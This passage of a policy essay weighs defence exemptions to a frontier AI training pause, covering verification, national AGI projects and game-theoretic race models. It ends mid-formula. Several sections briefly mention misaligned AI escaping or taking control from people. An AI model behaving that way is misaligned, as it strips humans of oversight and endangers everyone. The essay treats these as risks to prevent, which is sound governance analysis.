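A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and that each side finds any given flaw with a fixed probability, independently of the other. An attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender has not fixed it. If the attacker finds a share *a* of flaws and the defender finds and fixes a share *d*, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

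1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))¹⁰

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 95% | 39% |
| 95% | 50% | more than 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 22% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern supports part of the argument that defence needs the exemption. A defender that still finds only 50% of flaws does badly if its attackers find 95%. Defenders would also be worse off if a pause froze both sides at 50% than if both reached 95%. But the share of flaws each side finds also depends on how much code it searches. Defenders can raise their share by running an existing model for longer, without training a new one, although attackers can do the same.

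The table also shows how slow repairs reduce safety. If a bank's model finds 95% of the flaws but its engineers fix only about half of them in time, the bank is no safer than one whose model finds half and whose engineers fix all of those in time. Training a stronger model would not solve the problem of slow repairs.

Biology may favour attackers more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that may still struggle to find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. Where that is true, a lead in AI gives little protection, so a government cannot justify an exemption by the need to stay ahead.

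### The training run, the deployment and the secrecy

Nobody can say whether frontier training as a whole is offensive or defensive, because the same model can find a flaw for engineers to patch or for intruders to exploit. The answer is different for the training run, the model's deployment and the secrecy around both.

Training runs for attack and defence are almost impossible to tell apart. Training a model to write and analyse code well gives it the ability to do both, and the chips, power use and much of the data look the same from outside. Inspectors could examine the training code, but even if the developer intended only defence, others could use the model for attack. Training runs therefore belong in the top row of Jervis's table. The column depends on the field, because software perhaps favours defence at high levels of investment and biology perhaps favours attack.

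Deployment is easier to judge. A ministry that uses a model for defence can report the flaws it finds to the software's makers, who can publish fixes that anyone can check. An attack on a foreign network leaves different traces, though the victim may not find them for months. If inspectors can see where the model runs and where its findings go, the deployment moves much closer to the bottom row.

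Secrecy is some evidence of whether a project is meant for attack or defence. An attack that relies on an unknown flaw stops working once the target learns of the flaw and fixes it, but a patch still works after it is announced. Jervis's point about surprise therefore applies quite well to software. A defender still has good reasons to hide some things, including unfixed flaws and the layout of its own networks. Those reasons do not extend to hiding that a large training run exists, how much compute it will use or who can run the finished model.

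### Five questions for a defensive claim

These distinctions suggest five questions to ask a government that claims it needs an exemption for defence. The answers show where its argument is weak, but they cannot be combined into a score.

1. **Does the threat come from a party or an outsider?** If criminals or a country outside the pause pose the threat, the parties have a shared reason to help. In May, American and Chinese delegations discussed ways to keep non-state groups from exploiting powerful models. If a party poses the threat, the claimant should explain why it cannot ask for an inspection first. Bessent's Chinese models fit neither description neatly, because some are free to download and the attackers using them could be anyone. A pause that held would stop China from releasing stronger ones, though the existing ones would remain.

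2. **Would a system below the cap do?** A state keeps its existing models under a pause, and attackers with downloaded models would be working with a frozen frontier too, apart from what they gained through fine-tuning and better algorithms. The claimant should therefore name a defensive task that its existing models cannot do, and show that engineers or equipment are not the real shortage.

3. **Can others see that the use is defensive?** Rivals need evidence about the training run as well as the deployment. The two governments planned a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up an alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel could warn Beijing that an American model had escaped control, but it would not show what the Pentagon was training.

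4. **Does the claim end on a date?** Leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a rival that trusts the present government has to consider the next one. "Until the danger passes" is not a date, since the claimant would decide when the danger had passed. An end date also has to cover the model, because its weights would remain useful long after training stopped.

5. **Would the claimant accept the same claim from its rival?** Bessent told Congress that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Chinese officials could say the same with the roles reversed. Stanley defended American "dominance", which by definition both countries cannot have. Both could accept a right to repair their own networks.

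Jervis gives an example of officials overlooking this last question. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone, so the memorandum favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. An official who compares continuing only with "unilateral disarmament" also leaves out the option of both sides stopping.

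### Patching critical infrastructure with an existing model

Suppose a government uses a model trained before the pause to find and fix security flaws in the software that runs banks, hospitals and power grids. The main threat comes from outside attackers, an existing model can do much of the work, and foreign experts could track that work through the fixes that software companies publish. The government could set an end date for each round of work and would have little reason to object if its rival did the same.

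Defensive use of this kind would not normally need an exemption, since the draft treaties already permit it. The Treasury's work with the banks in May is close to this case, as is Project Gold Eagle, which Bessent described as a clearinghouse for what the government learns about resilience. However, Gold Eagle shares information among American agencies and would have to publish more before foreign governments could judge it.

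A government could abuse this programme by keeping secret some of the flaws it finds. Banks and ministries around the world use much of the same software, so a defence ministry could fix its own copies and leave its rival's open to attack. Publishing repairs would not expose this, because the ministry would choose which flaws to disclose. A rule that every flaw must be reported to the software's maker within a fixed time would help, if inspectors could compare the model's logs with the reports.

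A site could also get around the rules by fine-tuning repeatedly. With 1,000 H100s running at 35% of peak speed, it would need a little over three days to use the 10²³ FLOP that Scher and colleagues' draft allows for post-training. Unless inspectors added the rounds together, the site could run more than 100 a year and describe each as routine maintenance.

The government might also declare a data centre itself critical infrastructure and close it to inspectors for security reasons. That would turn a programme with a good defensive case into a military exemption, even if the work inside had not changed. A rival could accept the patching and still have reason to object to the closure.

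### Training a stronger model to counter a suspected foreign one

Now suppose intelligence agencies report that another party may be training above the cap at a hidden site, and the government responds by training a stronger model. The threat comes from a party this time, so inspections should come first. The government also can't show that existing models are inadequate, because it has not seen the model it fears. Its rivals would see only a large training run in a closed building, and an offensive project would look the same.

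A state cheating on the pause would probably have to keep each site below about 10,000 advanced chips to avoid detection by satellite. If GPT-6 Astra took at least four months on more than 100,000 chips, as William Fithian's estimate suggests, a site with 10,000 similar chips would need more than three years to do as much computing. Several hidden sites or better algorithms could shorten that time. The same site could match the training compute of Kimi K2 Thinking, which scores close to Grok 4, in about two weeks. A hidden project could therefore produce a capable model quickly, but it would probably need much longer, or a breakthrough in algorithms, to overtake the strongest models that existed when the pause began. That usually leaves rival states time to demand an inspection before copying the suspected violation.

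The defensive case is strongest when a government wants to know what a more advanced model could do to its networks. Jervis notes that a state that relies on missile submarines for its safety may study how to hunt submarines to learn how to hide its own. A limited test model could similarly help a government learn how to defend its networks. Since the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already allows carveouts for safety evaluations, the government could ask for permission to use such a model and accept supervision.

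Without that supervision, the claim is easy to abuse. A government can choose the most alarming reading of weak intelligence, refuse to publish the evidence on the grounds that it must protect its sources, and keep training after the suspicion turns out to be false. The accused state cannot prove that it has no hidden project, and it could use the claimant's new model to justify training its own. The claimant could then say that its original suspicion was right.

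## When the exemption is a national AGI project

The defensive claims so far were for a particular training run or use. A government could instead exempt a whole national AGI project, a state-led or state-funded programme to build artificial general intelligence. Rivals would find this much harder to tolerate, because the project would openly aim to build what the pause exists to prevent. No government has announced such a project on the scale of the leading companies' efforts. But an official American commission has asked Congress for one, and both the United States and China have programmes that could grow into one.

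### What the commission recommended

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, delivered that November, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which listed this recommendation first among the ten they considered most important.

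The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and fund them. Congress normally approves spending a year at a time, so multiyear contracts would let companies build expecting the government to still be paying several years later. The commission also proposed that the defence secretary give AI-related goods a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. A supplier must fill DX orders before all others, so a chip maker would have to serve the project ahead of its commercial customers.

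Reuters reporter Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. The commission also did not explain in its recommendation who would own the finished system, how secret the work would be or who would decide whether it was safe.

Even the goal was unclear, because the commission set two standards for AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A project could meet the first standard and claim that it still had to meet the second, so an exemption that lasted "until AGI" would have no agreed end.

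### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics answered that the nearly 800-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends building it, and offers no evidence that Beijing has the same goal. They compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

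The commission's own evidence, in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), supports a weaker claim than Helberg's. It includes a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, large subsidies for chip makers, and military work on drones, data processing and decision-making. A government can have that ambition and spend heavily on it without trying to build AGI before anyone else. The commission also found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and judged that China was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips alone with current technology.

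The commission received classified briefings and can put what it learns into a classified annex, so better evidence may exist out of public view. But other governments can judge only the published case, and they would see an official American body calling for a race on thin evidence.

The idea has since become less prominent in the commission's work. Two commissioners were still discussing it in February 2025, in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). But the topics listed for USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) include space, supply chains and electrification, not AGI. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the annual report's sweeping technology initiative was for quantum technology, with AI mentioned alongside it.

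USCC's March 2026 working paper, *Two Loops*, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about how China releases open models and collects data from its factories as they use AI. The commission's researchers warn that this could give China an advantage even if American controls on training compute succeed. This competition is different from a secret race to AGI, and a pause on large training runs would do little to stop it.

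### From Aschenbrenner's essay to government policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government project five months before the commission did. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. He expected the companies to work under something like defence contracts rather than be nationalised outright, while a core team of a few hundred researchers moved into a secure facility.

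Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would let its owner impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. He also thought American companies were too easy for Chinese spies to steal from. If the United States kept a comfortable lead, he argued, it could use some of that lead to work on safety, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves. In his plan the race comes before the agreement. A state that exempted its AGI project from an existing pause would instead be asking rivals to keep an agreement while it raced.

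Later proposals disagreed about a national AGI project. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, examined how such a project might be protected from spies and sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), partly because they expected rivals to sabotage one. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title but left companies to build frontier models.

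### American programmes in 2026

The Genesis Mission is the programme that sounds most like the commission's proposal. In the executive order that launched it in November 2025, President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models for science on them, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, so this is a science programme, not an AGI project. The mission could still be a starting point for one, because the department also maintains the country's nuclear weapons and has experience running secret laboratories. In December 2025 two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed agreements to take part.

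The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly about adopting AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the armed forces to receive the newest commercial models within about a month of their public release. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models faster and "from multiple vendors". Buying from several competing companies is not the same as running a single national project, though it makes the armed forces more dependent on frontier models.

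Congress came closest to addressing AGI directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that approach or reach AGI. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, a question the 2024 report left largely unanswered.

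The committee is a weak planning body. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and need meet only once every three months. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and it closes at the end of 2027. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by 1 April 2026, but as of 30 June no public document showed that it had. Even so, a committee that writes the Pentagon's AGI policy would be a natural place to draft a military exemption if a pause came in 2027.

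The newest body, the "Super Intelligence Force", is also the hardest to classify. On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The name is weak evidence of an AGI project, since the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Five days earlier Trump had signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. This suggests the force will have a supervisory role rather than develop AI itself. A foreign government could still reasonably worry about a force with that name under the country's intelligence chief.

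### What the Chinese state is doing

Chinese leaders have shown some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence explicitly aims to develop AGI. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, favours methods that learn from small amounts of data over ever larger language models, so the institute does not look like the centre of a frontier training programme.

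China has also run national technology projects before. USCC lists Project 596, which produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964, and the 863 and 973 state research programmes. It also cites an estimate that the state has put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014. In 2023 government departments set a target of raising national computing power by half in two years. These efforts give China the means for an AGI project, but they also serve many other purposes. USCC also cites research that found most government funds for strategic industries fall short of their goals.

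*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither public rhetoric nor evidence on investment shows China pursuing an AGI race. China's strategy of releasing strong models for anyone to download also suggests that it is not racing, since this would be an odd choice for a government that hoped to surprise its rivals. But a secret project would leave few public traces, and Beijing may have changed course since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025.

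The public record gives Chinese officials more reason to suspect an American AGI project than it gives Americans to suspect a Chinese one. It includes the commission's recommendation, Hegseth's memo and Trump's comparison with the Manhattan Project. None of these creates an AGI project, but analysts in Beijing who assume the worst could easily present them as parts of one.

### What a national project would change

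Without a national project, a government that wanted an exemption would first have to choose a company, give it defence contracts and find the chips. It would also have to explain to the company's competitors why they had to stop. A project that existed before the pause would already have researchers, data centres, contracts and perhaps first claim on new chips, so the government would only need to declare it exempt. Rivals would then have less time to respond, because most of the delay comes from preparation and a large cluster can pass the drafters' cap in hours.

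The project would also hide much of what outsiders can now see. Researchers move between companies and countries, developers publish test scores, and many strong models are free to download. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the movement of researchers and the open models as signs that no true race to AGI has begun. A state project would move leading researchers behind security clearances and the most capable chips into closed sites. Foreign governments would lose these signs when they most needed them, and security measures meant to stop spies would look to them like preparation for a breakthrough.

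Multiyear contracts would also give companies a reason to lobby for the exemption, and the cost of cancelling them would give legislators a reason to support it. Officials whose careers depended on the project would help judge whether the foreign threat that justified it still existed.

American leaders began the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work went on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving because the original reason had gone. By then the war against Japan had given leaders another reason to continue, so momentum does not fully explain why they did. But if a government promised to stop its AGI project once the danger passed, a rival could cite this case as a reason to doubt the promise.

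### The case for a national project

Supporters can reply that a national project would make AI easier to control. Several competing American companies now train frontier models, and each has a commercial reason to move quickly. A president could stop a single project with one order, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. The government would also depend less on companies that may refuse its terms, as the Pentagon found in a February 2026 contract dispute with Anthropic.

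Better security is a stronger point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, where a developer at level five can defend itself against top-priority operations by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three, and think reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. Model theft would be especially damaging during a pause, because it could spread a capability that nobody was allowed to build. States have more experience than software companies in guarding such secrets.

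Supporters could add that rivals would have one partner to negotiate with. The leader of a single project would know what the project had built and could promise to stop, while a government that relied on companies might not know everything they were doing.

These benefits would depend on how the government ran the project. Central control allows caution but does not guarantee it, and Hegseth's memo favours speed. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but its definition excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the excluded systems may be the most powerful. An exempt training project could therefore escape assessment. Concentrating the technology would also give enormous power to whoever controlled the project, including any future leader who wanted to misuse it.

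The security that protects a national project from theft conflicts with a pause, because it may also keep out inspectors. The automated checks that Scher and colleagues suggest for sensitive sites could ease this conflict. Governments can already negotiate agreements that bind their companies, and an official who runs an AGI project may be a poor choice to negotiate its limits.

The supporters' case is therefore much stronger for a project that all parties approve and monitor, like the middle option that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises, than for one that a single state exempts. The parties could agree on the project's security, its size and the conditions for stopping. If one state exempted its own project, the government that wanted to continue would make those decisions.

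### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing to AGI is against a country's own interest, even if it is likely to win. They first assume, as supporters of a race do, that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who controls it, and that other countries are racing or will. They later question whether AGI would give a decisive advantage and whether other countries are racing.

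Their main objection is that a race makes several disasters more likely. A misaligned AI, one that doesn't act as its users and designers intend, could take control from people, and a government or small group could misuse an aligned one. A rival that feared permanent defeat could start a war to prevent it. Rapid change could also gradually break down social institutions, or lead people to hand more and more decisions to AI. Solving alignment would directly address only the first of these dangers. The others need laws, treaties and public debate, which take time and openness that a secret race would not allow.

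A race would also weaken the safety research that its supporters rely on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer stays safe only while its most capable system remains below the level it knows how to handle. Tests can show when a system is about to pass that level, but they help only if the developer can then stop, and a developer that must beat a rival may continue anyway.

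Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the decisive advantage because it would require a large lead. Very advanced AI might defeat a country with today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. In their example, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, even if no single step between those levels would be decisive. A large lead is hard to keep if rivals can steal models, copy them through their public interfaces or attack the data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, could open a large gap very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no government would hold the advantage.

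They present the argument in a series of payoff tables for two states. The table below collects the values for one state, and higher numbers are better. They care about the order of the outcomes and put little weight on the exact figures.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
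| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top two rows, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back. In the third row, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race if there is any chance that the rival will race. The last row is the only one in which a state does better by holding back when its rival holds back.

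The trust required in the last row depends heavily on how much cooperation is worth. Suppose a government believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 5*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than one third. If mutual restraint were worth only 3.5 instead of 5, *p* would have to be greater than two thirds. The paper argues for the value of cooperation but does not measure it. A pause that worked well would supply much of that value, and an exempt AGI project would reduce it.

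### What if the rival is already racing?

The best answer to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that a rival may race anyway. The world would then face most of the risks of a race whether or not a second state joined, and a state that stayed out would give up its chance to prevent the rival from gaining a decisive advantage. In every row of the table, joining the race is worth more than holding back alone.

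The authors do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They call that certainty unrealistic, because no state is bound to race and each state's behaviour affects the others'. A country that starts racing may persuade its rival that racing is necessary and so bring about the danger it feared. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who model the race as a problem of trust, make the related argument that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

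This reply is strong before anyone has claimed an exemption and much weaker afterward. If the United States were considering an exempt AGI project while China kept to the pause, the paper would clearly advise against it, because the project would raise the risk of disaster and could create the Chinese competitor it was meant to defeat. Once the project existed, China would be much closer to the certainty that the paper calls unrealistic. China's estimate of *p* would fall, perhaps below one third, and the table that had favored restraint for the United States would then favor a Chinese project.

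China would still have reasons not to copy the United States. An AGI project can slow down or stop, so Beijing might be able to change Washington's choice through pressure or negotiation. The authors also mention, but set aside, the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory. In that case, if a second project made extinction noticeably more likely, China could be better off staying out even when it was sure that the United States was racing. Its leaders would hold back for this reason only if they believed that a second project would add a good deal to the danger.

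## Whether rivals would claim their own exemptions

Once one state has claimed a military exemption, its rival has to choose between keeping to the pause and claiming an exemption too. Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so researchers often treat the decision as a game, listing the possible outcomes and how each state ranks them. They disagree about whether the rival would also claim an exemption, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much a state fears defeat, how much it fears losing control of AI, and how much danger a second training project would add to that of the first.

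### Three games a rival could be playing

If a pause is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race that supporters of a national AGI project describe, each state would rather train than hold back, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither trained. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety scenarios built on simple games, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons does best by speeding up while the rival honestly holds back.

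In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to leave does better to hunt a hare. A state in this position keeps to the pause as long as its rival does, and trains AI models if its rival does.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each hopes the other will swerve, but a crash is worst for both. A state in a similar position would like to be the only one training AI. But if its rival is already training, it would rather stay out than have two dangerous projects running at once.

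A state may also face no dilemma at all, because it prefers to hold back whatever its rival does.

| Game | Best choice if the rival keeps to the pause | Best choice if the rival claims an exemption | Effect of one exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Train | Train | The rival copies, though the pause was already unstable |
| Stag hunt | Hold back | Train | The rival copies |
| Chicken | Train | Hold back | The rival does not copy, so it pays to claim first |
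| No dilemma | Hold back | Hold back | The rival does not copy |

A pause that has lasted for some time is evidence against a one-time prisoner's dilemma, since neither side would have kept to it. But states face the same choice repeatedly, and each can threaten to punish the other later. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two states might hold back only because each expects the other to copy any exemption. A rival that let an exemption pass would then give up the threat that had sustained the pause.

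The game can also change as the risk rises. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development over repeated rounds. In any single round, each earns 2 points if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe, so there is no dilemma. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each on average, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Being unsafe therefore leaves both worse off once the chance of disaster passes about 13%, even though it remains the tempting choice in every round. An official who looks only at this year's military balance would miss this accumulating risk.

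### If the race is a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume, as supporters of a race also must, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous even for the state in the lead.

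Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack the project before it was finished or steal its research, and that progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage is also the kind most likely to end in loss of control. They add that the few people who controlled the system would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race.

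Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above about 11%. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning holds whenever mutual restraint is much better than a race.

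The stag hunt model is reassuring about a pause that nobody has broken, but much less so after an exemption, because a state that sees its rival racing should race too. Katzke and Futerman make the same point when they explain that inspections work because neither side has reason to cheat, "since defection would be visible and lead to mutual defection". The pause holds because each state expects that claiming an exemption would lead its rival to claim one too.

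A rival might still hold back if it doubted that the exempt project was aiming at superintelligence. Here *p* is the chance that the project is more modest, and on these payoffs a one-in-five chance would be enough for the rival to hold back. Its decision therefore depends on what it knows about the project, and a military exemption would leave it knowing less. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to weaken the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects largely avoid this problem because they need huge, visible data centres that can be kept apart from the computers running military AI. A government that trains new models inside its defence facilities gives up that separation.

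In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Root (2026) also finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation, depending on how large each government thinks those risks are.

### How bad losing control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) that has not been peer reviewed, examines when a state would switch between racing and pausing. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, with ruinous results for both states. Pausing carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 point, and *C* is the harm from losing control on the same scale, so if *C* is 5, losing control is five times as bad as a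 safe win is good.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure what superintelligence would require. The authors' formulas then give these results:

- **If the rival pauses**, a state that also pauses has a 50% chance of a safe win. Racing raises that to about 70% but creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile only if *C* is below about 1.6.
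- **If the rival races**, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of a safe win and already faces a 12% chance of catastrophe from the rival's project. Joining the race raises its chance of a safe win to about 43% and the chance of catastrophe to 15%. Joining is worthwhile unless *C* is above about 8.9.

Between 1.6 and 8.9, a state keeps to the pause while its rival does and races when its rival races, so one exemption is enough to change its choice. Below 1.6 the pause fails even without an exemption, and above 8.9 it survives one. The range is wide because most of the danger is already present once the rival is racing. Joining in adds less than three percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and more than doubles the chance of winning safely. For the same reason, a game of Chicken does not arise at these settings.

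The limits move with the circumstances. The next table applies the same formulas to other cases.

| The state's position | Pauses alongside a pausing rival if *C* is above | Pauses even if the rival races if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead, with a 73% chance of winning if both choose alike | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Behind, with a 27% chance of winning if both choose alike | 2.8 | 13.4 |
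| Evenly matched, but the loser gets 0.3 points | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, with more doubt about what superintelligence requires | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A trailing state must fear losing control of AI much more than a leading state must before it will hold back. If both feared loss of control equally, China would therefore find an American exemption harder to tolerate than the United States would find a Chinese one. The situation in which the leader pauses and the trailing state races has been called "Subversion".

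The result for trailing states is weaker than it looks, because the model leaves out what a state would spend on racing. A state that is very far behind gains little by racing but also adds little danger, so racing is still its best choice in the model. In practice it would have to spend money, chips and diplomatic goodwill on a race it would almost certainly lose. China would probably be less far behind than that after an American exemption, and copying the exemption would stop the gap from growing but not close it.

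The model's "pause" also differs from the one in the draft treaties. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence first, but does so safely. Under a treaty that stopped all training, neither state would reach it, so a state that feared defeat would have less to lose by complying.

The choice depends on how leaders perceive *C*, whatever the real danger is. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters from scientists, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence is American or British and dates from 2023 and 2024, so it reveals little about what Chinese leaders think. Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the same research group at KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, concedes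 that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

### How much danger a second project adds

The figure of less than three percentage points assumes that the race ends when one state wins, so only the winner's system can go wrong. Roussel and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. But the loser might finish its own system later. If both states finished, and each system had an independent 15% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be nearly 28%, almost 13 points higher than with one system.

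In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the opposite assumption. They model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and grows more likely the further ahead it gets. A firm that trains while it is behind adds no danger until it takes the lead.

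When the risk of disaster is low, the only stable result is that both firms race. When it is high, both hold back to a safe pace. Between those levels, either result is stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Fear that a rival will race in future can also help keep both firms cautious now.

When the firms hold back in this model, the one in front stops and waits while the one behind trains at full speed until it catches up. Then both keep pace with safety. A rival that copied an exemption could in principle do the same, training until it drew level and then stopping. That would damage the pause without ending it. But the exempt state would have to stop first, and each side would need to be able to see how far the other had got.

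Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break away. A military project might never release its models, so the delay could be very long.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but their model describes companies. In it, both firms' profits grow when they advance equally, as happens in an expanding market. Two rival armies that advance equally may be no safer than before, so states would have less to gain than companies from racing together.

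Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to think, without a formal model, that a second project would add real danger even while it was behind. Their three risks are that a rival overtakes the racing state, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of the technology. A race would leave less time for safety research and reward whoever skipped it. Each additional project also makes a reckless step more likely, because when several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious of them decides the outcome for everyone. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

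The risk of war would grow too. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they cannot count AI capabilities in the same way, and tests of those capabilities are often unreliable. Two governments could each conclude that they were stronger and enter a crisis expecting to win. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the states that were losing regularly turned to direct military conflict. A rival that decides against claiming its own exemption may therefore resort to force instead.

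### A worked example

A single rule can combine these considerations. The numbers below are invented. A rival copies the exemption if

(*q* − *q′*)*D* > *rK* + *c*

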